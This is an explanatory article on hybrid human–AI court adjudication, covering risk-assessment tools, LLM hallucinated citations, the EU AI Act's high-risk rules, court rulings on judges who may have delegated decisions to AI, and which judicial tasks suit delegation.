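# Hybrid human–AI adjudication: dividing the work between judges and AI systems, and what makes the division succeed

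## What hybrid adjudication is

In hybrid adjudication, an AI system does part of the work on a court case, and a human judge makes the decision and is responsible for it. The system's work can range from modest tasks, such as pulling dates and amounts out of a contract, to ones close to the decision itself, such as scoring how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. American courts were using statistical scores in sentencing long before chatbots existed. Large language models (LLMs), which process and generate text, have since made it possible to use AI at almost every stage of a case.

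### The steps of a case

When a builder sues a homeowner over an unpaid invoice, the builder files a claim and the homeowner files a response, perhaps alleging that the new roof leaks. A court officer checks the papers and sorts the claim into the right list. A judge then reads the file, hears both sides and their witnesses, finds the facts (such as whether the roof leaked when the builder left), applies contract law to them and writes reasons. The loser may appeal.

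Software can help at nearly every one of these points. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), list many uses. At filing, a system can extract names, dates and sums and put them into a template. During sorting, it can group claims that raise the same legal question. Before the hearing, it can index a thick file by topic and date, or compare claim with response and list the points in dispute. Afterwards, it can produce the minutes, suggest related case law, draft a routine order, and check whether an appeal meets the formal requirements. CEPEJ holds that an LLM should not replace the judge's own assessment of the evidence in finding facts. This limit is hard to keep, because a system can influence the fact-finding even when it is only asked to prepare a chronology, for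 example by leaving out the email in which the homeowner first complained of the leak.

A bail decision runs through the same steps in a much shorter time. The police arrest someone for burglary, the prosecutor files a charge, and court staff pull the defendant's record. At a brief hearing, the judge decides whether the defendant goes home before trial and on what terms: a signed promise to return, a small cash bond, a large one, or no release at all. The central factual finding is a forecast of whether the defendant will come back to court or commit a crime in the meantime. The judge's reasons may run to a line or two, and a detained defendant can ask another court to review them. An AI system is usually used once, to produce a score after staff pull the record and before the hearing. In the builder's case, it may do six or seven small tasks, none of which looks much like deciding the case.

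### Risk scores, sorting tools and language models

Risk assessment tools use statistics to score how likely a defendant is to miss court or be rearrested. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American example, combines nine factors. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, the PSA's designers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to make scoring easy. The company behind COMPAS, a commercial rival, publishes little about how the tool works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Most of these tools are therefore AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one in real use that relied on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

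Such a tool produces a probability, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a defendant counts as "high risk". Statistics can't settle that choice, because a low cut-off jails more people who would have done no harm and a high one releases more people who will do harm. Researchers therefore often grade the tools with a measure that does not depend on the cut-off, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to fail than to a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Guessing by coin toss would give an AUC of 0.5. A 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, which makes the tools useful but far from certain.

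Extraction and sorting tools process documents rather than assess people. Lawyers in England and Wales have long used one such tool, technology assisted review, when they must disclose documents to the other side. They mark a batch by hand as relevant or irrelevant, a model learns the pattern, and the software searches the remaining thousands for similar documents. Court tools that route filings or fill in templates do comparable work. Errors are often easy to catch, because anyone can check an extracted date against its source page. Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing document leaves nothing to compare.

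An LLM learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, explains that public chatbots built on LLMs generate the most likely wording and do not look up answers in an authoritative database. They can therefore hallucinate, which means presenting false content, such as a non-existent case, as fact. CEPEJ distinguishes output that contradicts the source text from output that adds false or impossible material to it. An American judge gave an example of the second kind in a survey by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). After finishing a memo, a law clerk asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases in the tool's version were fake.

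The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches passages from a fixed collection, such as a country's statutes and reported cases, and the model then writes its answer from them. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building one such system for Pakistani law, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's judiciary. Retrieval makes an invented case less likely, but a model can still misstate what a real case decided. Jaitley and colleagues consider this kind of error harder to eliminate.

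### Where hybrid adjudication begins and ends

Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without a judge deciding the case. CEPEJ would prohibit this outright. The senior judges of England and Wales took the same position in October 2026, writing in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*, they also barred AI from displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion.

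The line between hybrid adjudication and ordinary office software is less clear, because search boxes and predictive text also contain AI. One judge in the American survey asked whether text prediction would count. A better test than whether a program contains AI is whether it does part of the work on the particular case, by selecting, arranging, scoring or wording something the judge then relies on. A machine-made summary of a witness statement meets this test, but autocomplete in the judge's email does not.

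A judge's signature is not enough to make adjudication hybrid in substance. Delegation here means that the judge lets the system settle a question that the law requires the judge to decide, and it can happen without anyone announcing it. Its opposite is an override, in which the judge departs from the system's recommendation. If a court's judges never override the system, either the system is perfect or the judges are only signing automated decisions, and a defendant cannot easily tell which.

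### The claim and the model behind it

Supporters of hybrid adjudication expect it to combine the speed and consistency of machines with judges' fairness and protection of rights. *Judgment by Algorithm* (2025), a policy proposal with case studies from Estonia, China, South Africa and the United States, claims that using AI as an aid under human supervision makes courts measurably more efficient while keeping fairness and accountability intact. Case studies are weak support for such a strong claim, because they rarely show how the same court would have performed without the system. Alan Albright, a federal judge in Texas, makes a more modest claim in *Judges On AI*. He suggests that AI could take over administrative and organisational work, leaving judges more time for the issues that the parties contest.

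Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a simple model that makes the idea precise, at least for criminal cases. Let Y be the outcome that matters, for instance whether a released defendant returns to court. The system uses recorded facts X, such as age, charge and criminal history, to produce a prediction M = f(X). The judge has X too, along with unrecorded facts U that emerge in the courtroom. The judge is also affected by noise ε, which includes fatigue and vivid cues with little or no predictive value for Y. The judge's prediction is therefore H = g(X, U, ε). The functions f and g represent how the system and the judge turn information into predictions. The judge then makes the decision D, with or without seeing M.

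Suppose two defendants have identical records, each with one missed court date, so the system gives them the same score. The first missed his date because he was in hospital. The second yawns through the hearing. A judge who treats the hospital stay as an excuse has used U to improve on the score, while a judge who jails the second man for yawning has added error. If the judge and the system each corrected the other's weakness, they would achieve complementarity, which means doing better together than either does alone. This is a demanding standard, because a judge who improves with the system's help but still predicts worse than the system alone has not met it.

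The distinction between U and ε is a weak point in the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count an expression of remorse as U and demeanour as noise, but in a real courtroom the same facial expression may be both, and judges have no sure way to tell useful impressions from useless ones. Judges may not even make full use of X. In Dhami and Ayton's 2001 experiment on bail decisions, a rule that used only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5% of participants. In asylum and immigration cases, researchers have found extreme differences between judges who received their cases at random.

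The model is also limited by how well Y can be measured. A missed court date is easy to record. Rearrest is a poorer measure because it depends on how much crime the police detect. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The builder's claim has no Y, because no later event will show whether the judge read the contract correctly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk assessment as their case partly because the correctness of a legal opinion is so hard to measure. The model is an analogy outside bail, sentencing and parole. Even in those decisions, judges may properly weigh things other than prediction, such as deterrence and just punishment.

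The model helps separate three questions that people often confuse: how well the system predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, an accurate score doesn't change outcomes if judges ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from present evidence that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

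### Why the split is not clean

Under European human rights law, the right to a fair trial includes a hearing "within a reasonable time", so speed is part of fairness. The division of labour in the claim assumes that the two are separate. A builder who waits four years for payment may be out of business by the time the judgment arrives, and a defendant in custody spends each day of delay in jail. A system that shortens the wait therefore contributes directly to fairness, and even a careful judge may be failing people if the backlog is enormous.

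Sorting affects rights, because a system that groups the homeowner's defence with two hundred standard disputes partly determines how closely anyone will read it. The effect is clearer with risk scores, which build in a choice about fairness. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, with 50 future reoffenders in one and 20 in the other, and a tool flags 80% of the reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups. In the first group, 40 flags are correct and 10 are false, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the second, 16 are correct and 16 are false, so a flag is right only half the time, even though the error rates are the same. Adjusting the tool to make a flag equally reliable in both groups would make the error rates unequal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a tool generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody has to choose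 between them, usually well before a judge opens the file, and the tool then applies that choice to every case.

It is no safer to assume that judges will do their share of the work well. Experiments and court records both provide evidence of bias among judges and jurors against people outside their own group. Human review can protect a defendant's rights, but whether it does so in a given court has to be checked.

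### Why courts want it, and how far it has gone

Courts turn to these systems largely because they have too many cases for their judges. Mehmood and colleagues report that Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 8 in Brazil, 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales. They also report that Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82% of them in the trial courts.

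Two of those comparisons need correcting. The figure of 22 matches the 2022 average that the journal eucrim gives for all of Europe; for the EU alone, Eurostat counted 15.7 in 2024, according to Croatia Week's *Croatia has more judges per capita than any other EU country* (2026). For England and Wales, the Council of Europe counts 2.6 professional judges per 100,000 people, against a median of 17.6 among its members. The difference between 2.6 and 30 probably comes from lay magistrates, who are not professional judges but hear most minor cases. *Etude de pays comparables* (Jean, 2010) gives the same explanation for Britain's low count of professionals and puts the magistrates' share at more than 90% of the caseload. On professional judges alone, England and Wales is not far above Pakistan. It manages partly because it handed most routine cases to lay magistrates long ago, which is one way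 of dividing a judge's work.

There is some evidence that AI can help with the shortage. In a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, Mehmood and colleagues found that districts resolved more cases when more of their judges had the tool and training in how to use it. European courts have mostly begun with simpler tasks. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed Council of Europe member states, and 46% of the 33 that replied said their courts used generative AI, mainly for summaries and editorial help. None mentioned using it to estimate the outcome of a case.

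The best figures for the United States come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues at Northwestern University. They drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 federal judges, in proportion to the four types of judge, and received 112 replies in December 2025. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Judges preferred tools built into legal research services to general chatbots. The most common use was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Of the 110 who answered the question about uses, only five said that AI helped to inform decisions, two said they used it to draft documents for filing in a case, and two said they used it to "make decisions", though it is unclear from the survey what those two meant.

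These numbers are imprecise. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported that the researchers put the margin of error at about nine percentage points either way, and that margin does not cover the chance that the 390 judges who did not respond differ from those who did. Only six appeal judges replied. Fifteen judges named a tool that they used, three of them weekly, but then said that they did not use AI in their work. The figures for staff are less reliable still, because the judges were reporting on other people. They put legal research with AI at 39.8% among those who work in their chambers, and some admitted that they did not know what their clerks did. A third of judges permitted staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

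Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that thirteen state and federal judges told researchers in late 2025 that they used AI mainly for lower-risk tasks. Several compared it to an intern whom they would trust only with questions where they already knew the general answer. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that by the following March, federal judges were trying AI on jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. One of them, Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of Florida, had used a tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

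## Which decisions the law reserves for a judge

Before a court gives any of a judge's work to an AI system, it has to know which parts the law reserves for judges. Constitutions and human rights treaties cover this only in general terms, because their drafters had no reason to imagine a judge who was not a person. Newer AI statutes are more specific. The most practical guidance comes from a few rulings since 2024 in which courts had to decide how to handle decisions that AI might have written.

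### Treaties, constitutions and statutes

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the same right in cases under EU law and adds a right to an effective remedy. Neither article contains the word "human". The European Court of Human Rights came close to requiring human judges in *Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), a case about irregular judicial appointments. It held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity, and it is hard to see what moral integrity would mean in software.

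The same court has interpreted Article 6 as requiring judges to examine the parties' submissions properly. A judge who reads only a machine's summary of the file may not have met that duty, but a party will struggle to prove it. In *Kraska v Switzerland* (1993), a Swiss federal judge had said in open court that there had not been time to read the whole file, and the European court still found no violation.

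Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is more explicit. Article 92 entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. German lawyers generally take Article 92 to mean human judges, which rules out a statute that gives contested cases to a machine. Requiring judges to justify every departure from an AI system's suggestion raises a subtler problem under Article 97, because they would then answer to something besides the law. But much of what German courts do is not judicial power in the sense of Article 92. A creditor can apply for a payment order for an undisputed debt, and the code of civil procedure lets the court process the application by machine. The builder with the unpaid invoice could obtain such an order without a judge looking at the claim. A judge would look at it only if the homeowner objected, for example because the roof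 leaked.

Article 15 of the AI law Italy passed in September 2025 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. This covers every stage from evidence to judgment, but it reserves only the decisions themselves. A judge who asks an AI system for a draft and adopts it after real thought has arguably decided the case, but a judge who adopts it unread has not. The article provides no way to tell which of these happened.

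China's Supreme People's Court adopted a similar principle in December 2022. Under it, AI may only assist judges, however advanced the technology becomes. It may not decide in their place, and they may treat its output only as a reference. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, as Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports. Such different legal systems can agree on this principle partly because it doesn't specify how much of an AI's output a judge may adopt.

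### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more than it regulates judges. A system counts as "high-risk" if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. Systems meant for similar work in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, also count. Courts may use high-risk systems, but the systems' makers and users have duties of testing, documentation and human oversight.

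Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for someone else's assessment. A system that profiles individuals can never use the exemption, and a bail score can fairly be called profiling. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, set out how it reads these rules. The table gives the Commission's main examples for courts.

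| Use | Classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk | Interprets facts and law and applies the law |
| Drafting small-claims rulings or payment orders from templates | High-risk | Too close to the decision |
| Picking precedents by analysing the facts, and suggesting how they apply | High-risk | Assists in the core judicial task |
| Searching case law by keyword or field of law | Not high-risk | Works as a search engine |
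| Sorting claims by legal type | Exempt | Narrow or preparatory task |
| Sorting claims and recommending whether they are admissible | High-risk | Involves a substantive assessment |
| Building a chronology from the evidence | Not high-risk | Organises material without evaluating it |
| Transcribing a hearing | Not high-risk | Technical recording |
| Polishing the style of a judge's draft | Exempt | Improves finished human work |
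| Checking a judge's draft for facts it fails to address | Exempt | Improves finished human work, if it suggests no answers |

A court cannot avoid the rules by splitting a tool into harmless parts. The Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts and groups the facts, finds similar past decisions and proposes text for the new one. The extraction module alone could be exempt, but the Commission would assess the combination, which is high-risk. The chronology is the most doubtful entry on the list, because a timeline that leaves something out can sway the fact-finding, as with the homeowner's missing email. The Commission concedes a similar point about transcripts, saying its answer could change once a system starts to select the key arguments.

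Promising that a judge will read everything does not change the classification either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Human oversight is a duty that applies once a system is classified as high-risk. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the court, as the user, to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

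The statement that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity" appears only in a recital of the EU AI Act. Recitals form the Act's explanatory preamble and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties. A European court still has to look to its country's constitution and the right to a fair trial for a binding rule that a human must decide.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the list of uses that includes the courts. National Law Review and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give the new date. A court that installed a drafting tool at the end of 2026 would have about a year before the oversight rules took effect.

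### What courts did when they suspected delegation

In Quebec, an association of residential care providers and one of its members claimed about C$1,225,000 from the public health authority. Their contract required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days, but they had waited nearly three years. An arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025. The claimants asked the Superior Court to annul the award, partly because they believed AI had written it, and the court annulled it in 2026. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award written by AI before.

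Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, published extracts that show how the judge reasoned from the evidence in the footnotes. The arbitrator's own analysis relied on one article and four rulings. Nobody could find the article, and none of the rulings existed. All his other case references were in passages summarising the parties' arguments. The health authority objected that no expert had testified about AI, but the judge thought the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, was enough. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abdicated the task of reviewing the result.

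That inference is uncertain. Invented rulings prove that nobody checked the citations, but the arbitrator might have reached his own view first and then asked a chatbot for support. The Quebec Superior Court (2026) also rejected the claimants' other argument, that the 90-day limit was unlawful, citing a genuine appeal ruling that had enforced a 120-day notice clause in a construction dispute. The court thus annulled the decision because of how the arbitrator had reached it, even though real law could have supported the result.

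In the Argentine case, a judge in Esquel, in the province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two years and six months in prison for robbery in June 2025, according to the appeal ruling of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel. The appeal judges noticed a leftover phrase in the judge's reasons that pointed to an AI tool. They compared the judgment with the province's rules, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which allow such tools under a compulsory protocol. They annulled the conviction on 15 October 2025 (CIJur, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025). A later ruling of the Poder Judicial del Chubut, *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef*, re-examined the annulment.

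Colombia's Constitutional Court reached the opposite result in a case where the judge used AI more openly. A mother had sued a health insurer over fees and transport for her autistic son's therapy. The appeal judge asked ChatGPT legal questions about the boy's rights and copied the questions and answers into the reasons for the ruling (Corte Constitucional, bulletin, 2024). Doubt about where the final decision had come from led the court to examine a possible breach of due process, according to the legal website Lexir (2024). The court found no breach, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before using the chatbot (Corte Constitucional, *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, 2024). It ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the courts, to circulate the ruling to every court in the country. Giammalva Bonfigli points out in *Copiar y pegar* that the Colombian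 and Argentine courts both relied on the principle of the natural judge, the right to have one's case decided by the judge whom the law assigned to it in advance.

In South Africa, a wealthy father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting (temporary) judge ruled for the mother and ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father appealed. Shortly before the hearing of his urgent appeal against that order, the father's lawyers submitted a list of errors in the acting judge's citations. The High Court's judgment in *FJL v TGO* (2026) puts the number of errors at 11, although its table has 12 entries. Some real cases had the wrong reference, and some quotations joined passages from different judgments. One case, which the acting judge cited in five paragraphs, did not exist. Both sides accepted the list and agreed that the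 errors had not come from the mother's barrister.

All three appeal judges dismissed the father's appeal in July 2026, and two of them declined to discuss AI. Ingrid Opperman, writing separately, called AI the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to answer. Opperman held that the matter should go to a disciplinary body. She also reconsidered the school order under genuine authorities and reached the same result. If the evidence had shown that "the true decision maker was a machine", Opperman would have found a breach of section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees the right to have a court decide a legal dispute in a fair public hearing. That remark does not bind other courts, because the outcome did not depend on it.

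Opperman also quoted a much harsher rule from India. Four weeks earlier, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Indian Supreme Court had set aside a company tribunal's ruling and declared that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether they affected the result directly or indirectly. That rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it also makes a party who won on good grounds start again because of a stray invented citation. The Quebec judge expressly said that an award might survive if the AI use was minimal or concerned a minor issue. Part of the difference between Quebec and South Africa comes from the courts' powers. Opperman could decide the school question afresh, while the Quebec judge could not review the merits of an arbitrator's award and could only annul it or let it stand.

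### The delegation test and the older rule on clerks

In each case, the test is whether the person appointed by the law or the parties exercised their own judgment on the points that decided the case. Using AI does not settle this either way. The Colombian ruling survived even though the judge pasted a chatbot's words into the reasons, because the judge had already decided the case. The Quebec award was set aside because all of its legal support came from material the arbitrator had not checked. To apply the test, a court needs to know when the judge formed a view, what the judge verified and how far the reasoning depended on the system.

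Courts have long asked much the same question about human assistants. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an award in 1999 as assistant to a South African arbitrator. The losing side learned of this from the arbitrator's bill and went to court. It lost in the Supreme Court of Appeal because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. The appeal judges asked "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Milo had drafted from the arbitrator's views and under his direction, and the arbitrator had then reworked the text. The Quebec Superior Court likewise accepts research assistants, clerks, translators and conversations with colleagues, as long as the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting.

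American judges had already applied a version of the rule to statistical scores. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. It forbade them to use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence.

The comparison between LLMs and clerks is weakest when they write the first draft. A clerk usually drafts from instructions, can ask the judge about anything they don't cover, and can later tell an inquiry who decided what. An LLM given a case file and asked for a judgment can choose the outcome as well as write the reasons, and its prose doesn't show which choices were the judge's and which were its own. Some judges give their clerks only a file and a deadline, but that breaks the older rule too.

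### Quebec's stricter line

Quebec's four levels of court have since gone further than the delegation test. On 31 August 2026, their chief judges signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. These guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of the analytical reasons. A judge who decides first, has AI draft the reasons and checks every word could pass the delegation test but would still go against this advice.

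CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the guidelines let judges use AI to correct or rephrase text they have already written, except for draft judgments. The European Commission lists such editing among its exempt uses. The other uses allowed in Quebec are mainly clerical: arranging facts the judge has already identified into a chronology, summarising a document or testimony in purely descriptive terms, or finding a passage in a specified source.

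The guidelines distinguish descriptive selection, which reproduces what someone said and in what order, from normative selection, which settles what is relevant, decisive or credible. Only the judge may make normative selections. But any summary has to leave something out, and choosing what to omit is partly a judgment about relevance. The courts' safeguard is a full check against the source, which they admit can cancel out the time saved.

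The guidelines include a flat instruction not to use AI to formulate the reasons for a decision. This falls short of a ban, because the courts describe the whole document as recommendations, as does their press release, the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). An optional checklist at the end of the guidelines covers whether the judge worked out an analysis before opening the tool and kept a record of it. A judge who did both would have the evidence that the South African appeal judges lacked.

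The guidelines are cautious partly because the courts had no approved, secure tool to offer, and because the newspaper La Presse had reported in March 2026 on a Quebec decision that cited non-existent cases. Less than a year before the guidelines, the Superior Court had been less cautious. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reported that some 20 judges could use AI in a closed test environment for research, translation and draft judgments, though not for deliberation. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) explains that several judges had already been using such tools on their own, without oversight. The guidelines provide for periodic review and list the arrival of a secure tool as one reason to revise them.

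### Is there a right to a human judge?

A stronger claim lies behind many of these rules: a party has a right to a human judge even if a machine would decide just as well. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, an article from a South African law firm, derives such a right from that country's constitution. Together with the Quebec court's reasoning on arbitrators, it yields an argument that runs like this:

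1. Whoever exercises judicial power must be accountable for it.
2. A party has a right to be heard by whoever decides the case.
3. The reasons for a decision must be the decider's own.
4. A machine cannot be accountable in the required sense. If a judge merely signs its output, the person who heard the case has not decided it, and the reasons are not that person's own.
5. A party therefore has a right to have a human judge consider the case and decide it.

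The accountability premise has firm support in South African law, where the constitution provides for a "woman or man" to hold judicial office and prescribes an oath. It is a good argument against full automation but a weaker one against hybrid adjudication, because a named judge still signs the judgment. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the signing judge or the program's creator should answer for an error in an AI-written judgment. Quebec's courts place full responsibility on the judge. But if formal responsibility were enough, a judge could satisfy this premise by signing drafts unread, so the argument needs its other premises.

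The premise about being heard rests on an old maxim that he who decides must hear. South Africa's Constitutional Court has held that a fair hearing includes proper consideration by the court. That case concerned a court that had overlooked material, so Webber Wentzel extends the principle by applying it to a judge who lets a machine consider the case. A sceptic can reply that a system that processes every page has attended to the case better than a judge who skimmed it. The disagreement is then over whether hearing someone means taking in the information or requires a person who understands what it is like to be on trial.

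The premise about reasons combines a claim about quality with a claim about authority. On quality, Quebec's Court of Appeal has observed that judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to write the reasons for it. Researchers could test whether judges reconsider more often when they start from a machine's draft than when they write from scratch. If they do, the claim would support using the machine. On authority, the Quebec judge quoted a scholar for whom the issue is partly whether the deciding court itself has offered an acceptable justification, even where somebody else could easily supply one, and better drafting by a machine would not resolve that issue.

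Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, rejects the emphasis on how a judgment is made. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he imagines opinion-writing contests between a program and human judges, evaluated by human experts. If the program's opinions regularly prove at least as persuasive, and its operators can protect it from hacking, Volokh would in principle accept it as a judge, since it would be no less reliable and would cost less. Litigants cannot inspect a human judge's mind either. They rely on the written reasons and the chance to appeal, and both would remain available. The Quebec award fits this view quite well. If its footnotes had cited real precedents and the outcome had been the same, the losing side would have had little to complain about except the identity of the author.

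One reply is that persuasive opinions can be wrong. The Quebec judge noted that false citations often look exactly like genuine ones, and a polished opinion can misstate a witness's evidence in ways an expert would notice only by reading the transcript. Volokh's contest could include such checks, so this objection is more a reason to improve the test than to reject the idea, and it weakens as systems improve. Another reply is that human judges make different mistakes from one another, and an appeal can expose one judge's peculiarity, whereas a single system used in every court may repeat its mistake in thousands of cases, including on appeal.

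Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a reply that does not depend on machines judging worse than people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, so that judge and defendant could in principle change places. A machine cannot meet this condition because it can never stand trial. But if a system made fewer mistakes about bail than a human judge, keeping the judge to preserve this relationship would mean jailing some people who would have come back to court. Anyone who values fair procedure only for its results will reject that trade-off.

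Neither side of this debate gives much support to a judge who signs a draft unread. Volokh thinks the court should have tested the system first, while the opposing view is that nobody has judged the case. Parties to an arbitration have more freedom because they can consent. Milo describes a service that the American Arbitration Association launched in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The system summarises the submissions, the parties check the summaries, the system drafts an award, and a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises it.

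The right would be hard to enforce in court even if every judge accepted it. Webber Wentzel explains that South African judges deliberate in confidence and that a litigant needs cogent evidence to rebut the presumption that they honour their oath. The litigant cannot see the drafting process, which is the most likely source of that evidence. In *FJL v TGO*, both sides agreed that there were false citations, but that was not enough for a finding that AI had written anything. Unless judges have to disclose what an AI system contributed, the right mainly protects parties whose judge carelessly left evidence of using one.

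## Choosing which tasks to give to the system

The law reserves the decision for the judge, but courts may give an AI system much of the work that leads up to it. A task is a good candidate if someone can check the answer more quickly than they could do the task, mistakes can be undone, and the parties do not dispute the point.

### The case for each criterion

An answer is checkable if a second person can confirm or refute it from the file or a public record, as with the date on a builder's invoice. The fairness of a contract term can't be checked this way. Without checkable answers, a court can't measure how often the system is wrong before using it, and a judge can't tell whether it is wrong in a particular case. Human judges' answers to such questions can't be checked either, but judges have the legal authority to decide them.

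Giving a task to an AI system saves the court time only if checking the output is faster than doing the task, or if the judge skips the check. An American federal judge tried both kinds of task on a trial about Texas's 2021 election law, with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript, and described the results in *Judging AI* (2025). The judge loaded the record into Merlin, a retrieval-augmented search tool made for lawyers, and asked how voters can cast a ballot from their cars. Within seconds, Merlin produced a summary with links to the supporting testimony, so the judge could check a statement with one click.

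The judge then asked for findings and conclusions on a single free-speech claim. Merlin, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced twelve pages. Only two or three were relevant, and some of the rest concerned parties who had already left the case. The judge had already published the real ruling, and so was well placed to notice these problems. Newer models would probably stay closer to the question, but a judge checking a draft finding would still have to know what evidence it leaves out, and learning that takes nearly as long as writing the finding.

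A mistake is reversible if somebody is likely to notice it and a procedure exists to correct it before it does lasting harm. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen) reports on focus groups with twelve judges, including a British judge who thought AI could handle all requests for extra time because "if it goes wrong, it's reversible". If a homeowner wrongly gets another week to respond to a builder's claim, the builder can complain and has lost little, but a defendant who wrongly spends a week in jail can't get that week back.

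Disputed points go to the judge rather than the system because the parties came to court to have a judge decide them. Agreement between the parties is also a check on the facts, because each would object to a wrong fact that hurt their case. Silence is weaker evidence, because a defendant who never answers a claim may not have understood it, so even the routine checks before a default judgment need some care.

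These criteria leave the system only routine work, but there seems to be enough of it to be worth delegating, even if hard questions take up most of a judge's time. One of the British judges estimated that three-quarters of a typical English judgment consists of the facts, the statute and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write all of that. This is one judge's impression, and in a trial court many of those facts are in dispute.

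### An air-passenger claim, step by step

Suppose a passenger flew from Frankfurt to Lisbon in 2025, arrived nearly four hours late and sued the airline. Under EU Regulation 261/2004, as the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted it, an airline owed a fixed sum for a delay of three hours or more. It did not have to pay if it proved that extraordinary circumstances caused the delay and that no reasonable measures would have avoided it.

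The court first needs the flight number, the date, and the scheduled and actual arrival times. Extracting these details meets all four criteria, since airport records confirm them and the parties rarely disagree about them. But someone must first define "arrival". The Court of Justice has held that a flight arrives when a door opens, not when the wheels touch the runway. A system that used landing times from a flight-tracking website could record a delay of 3 hours 5 minutes as 2 hours 55 minutes, and the passenger would lose. The compensation depends on distance and is €400 for this route. An ordinary program can calculate it without a language model.

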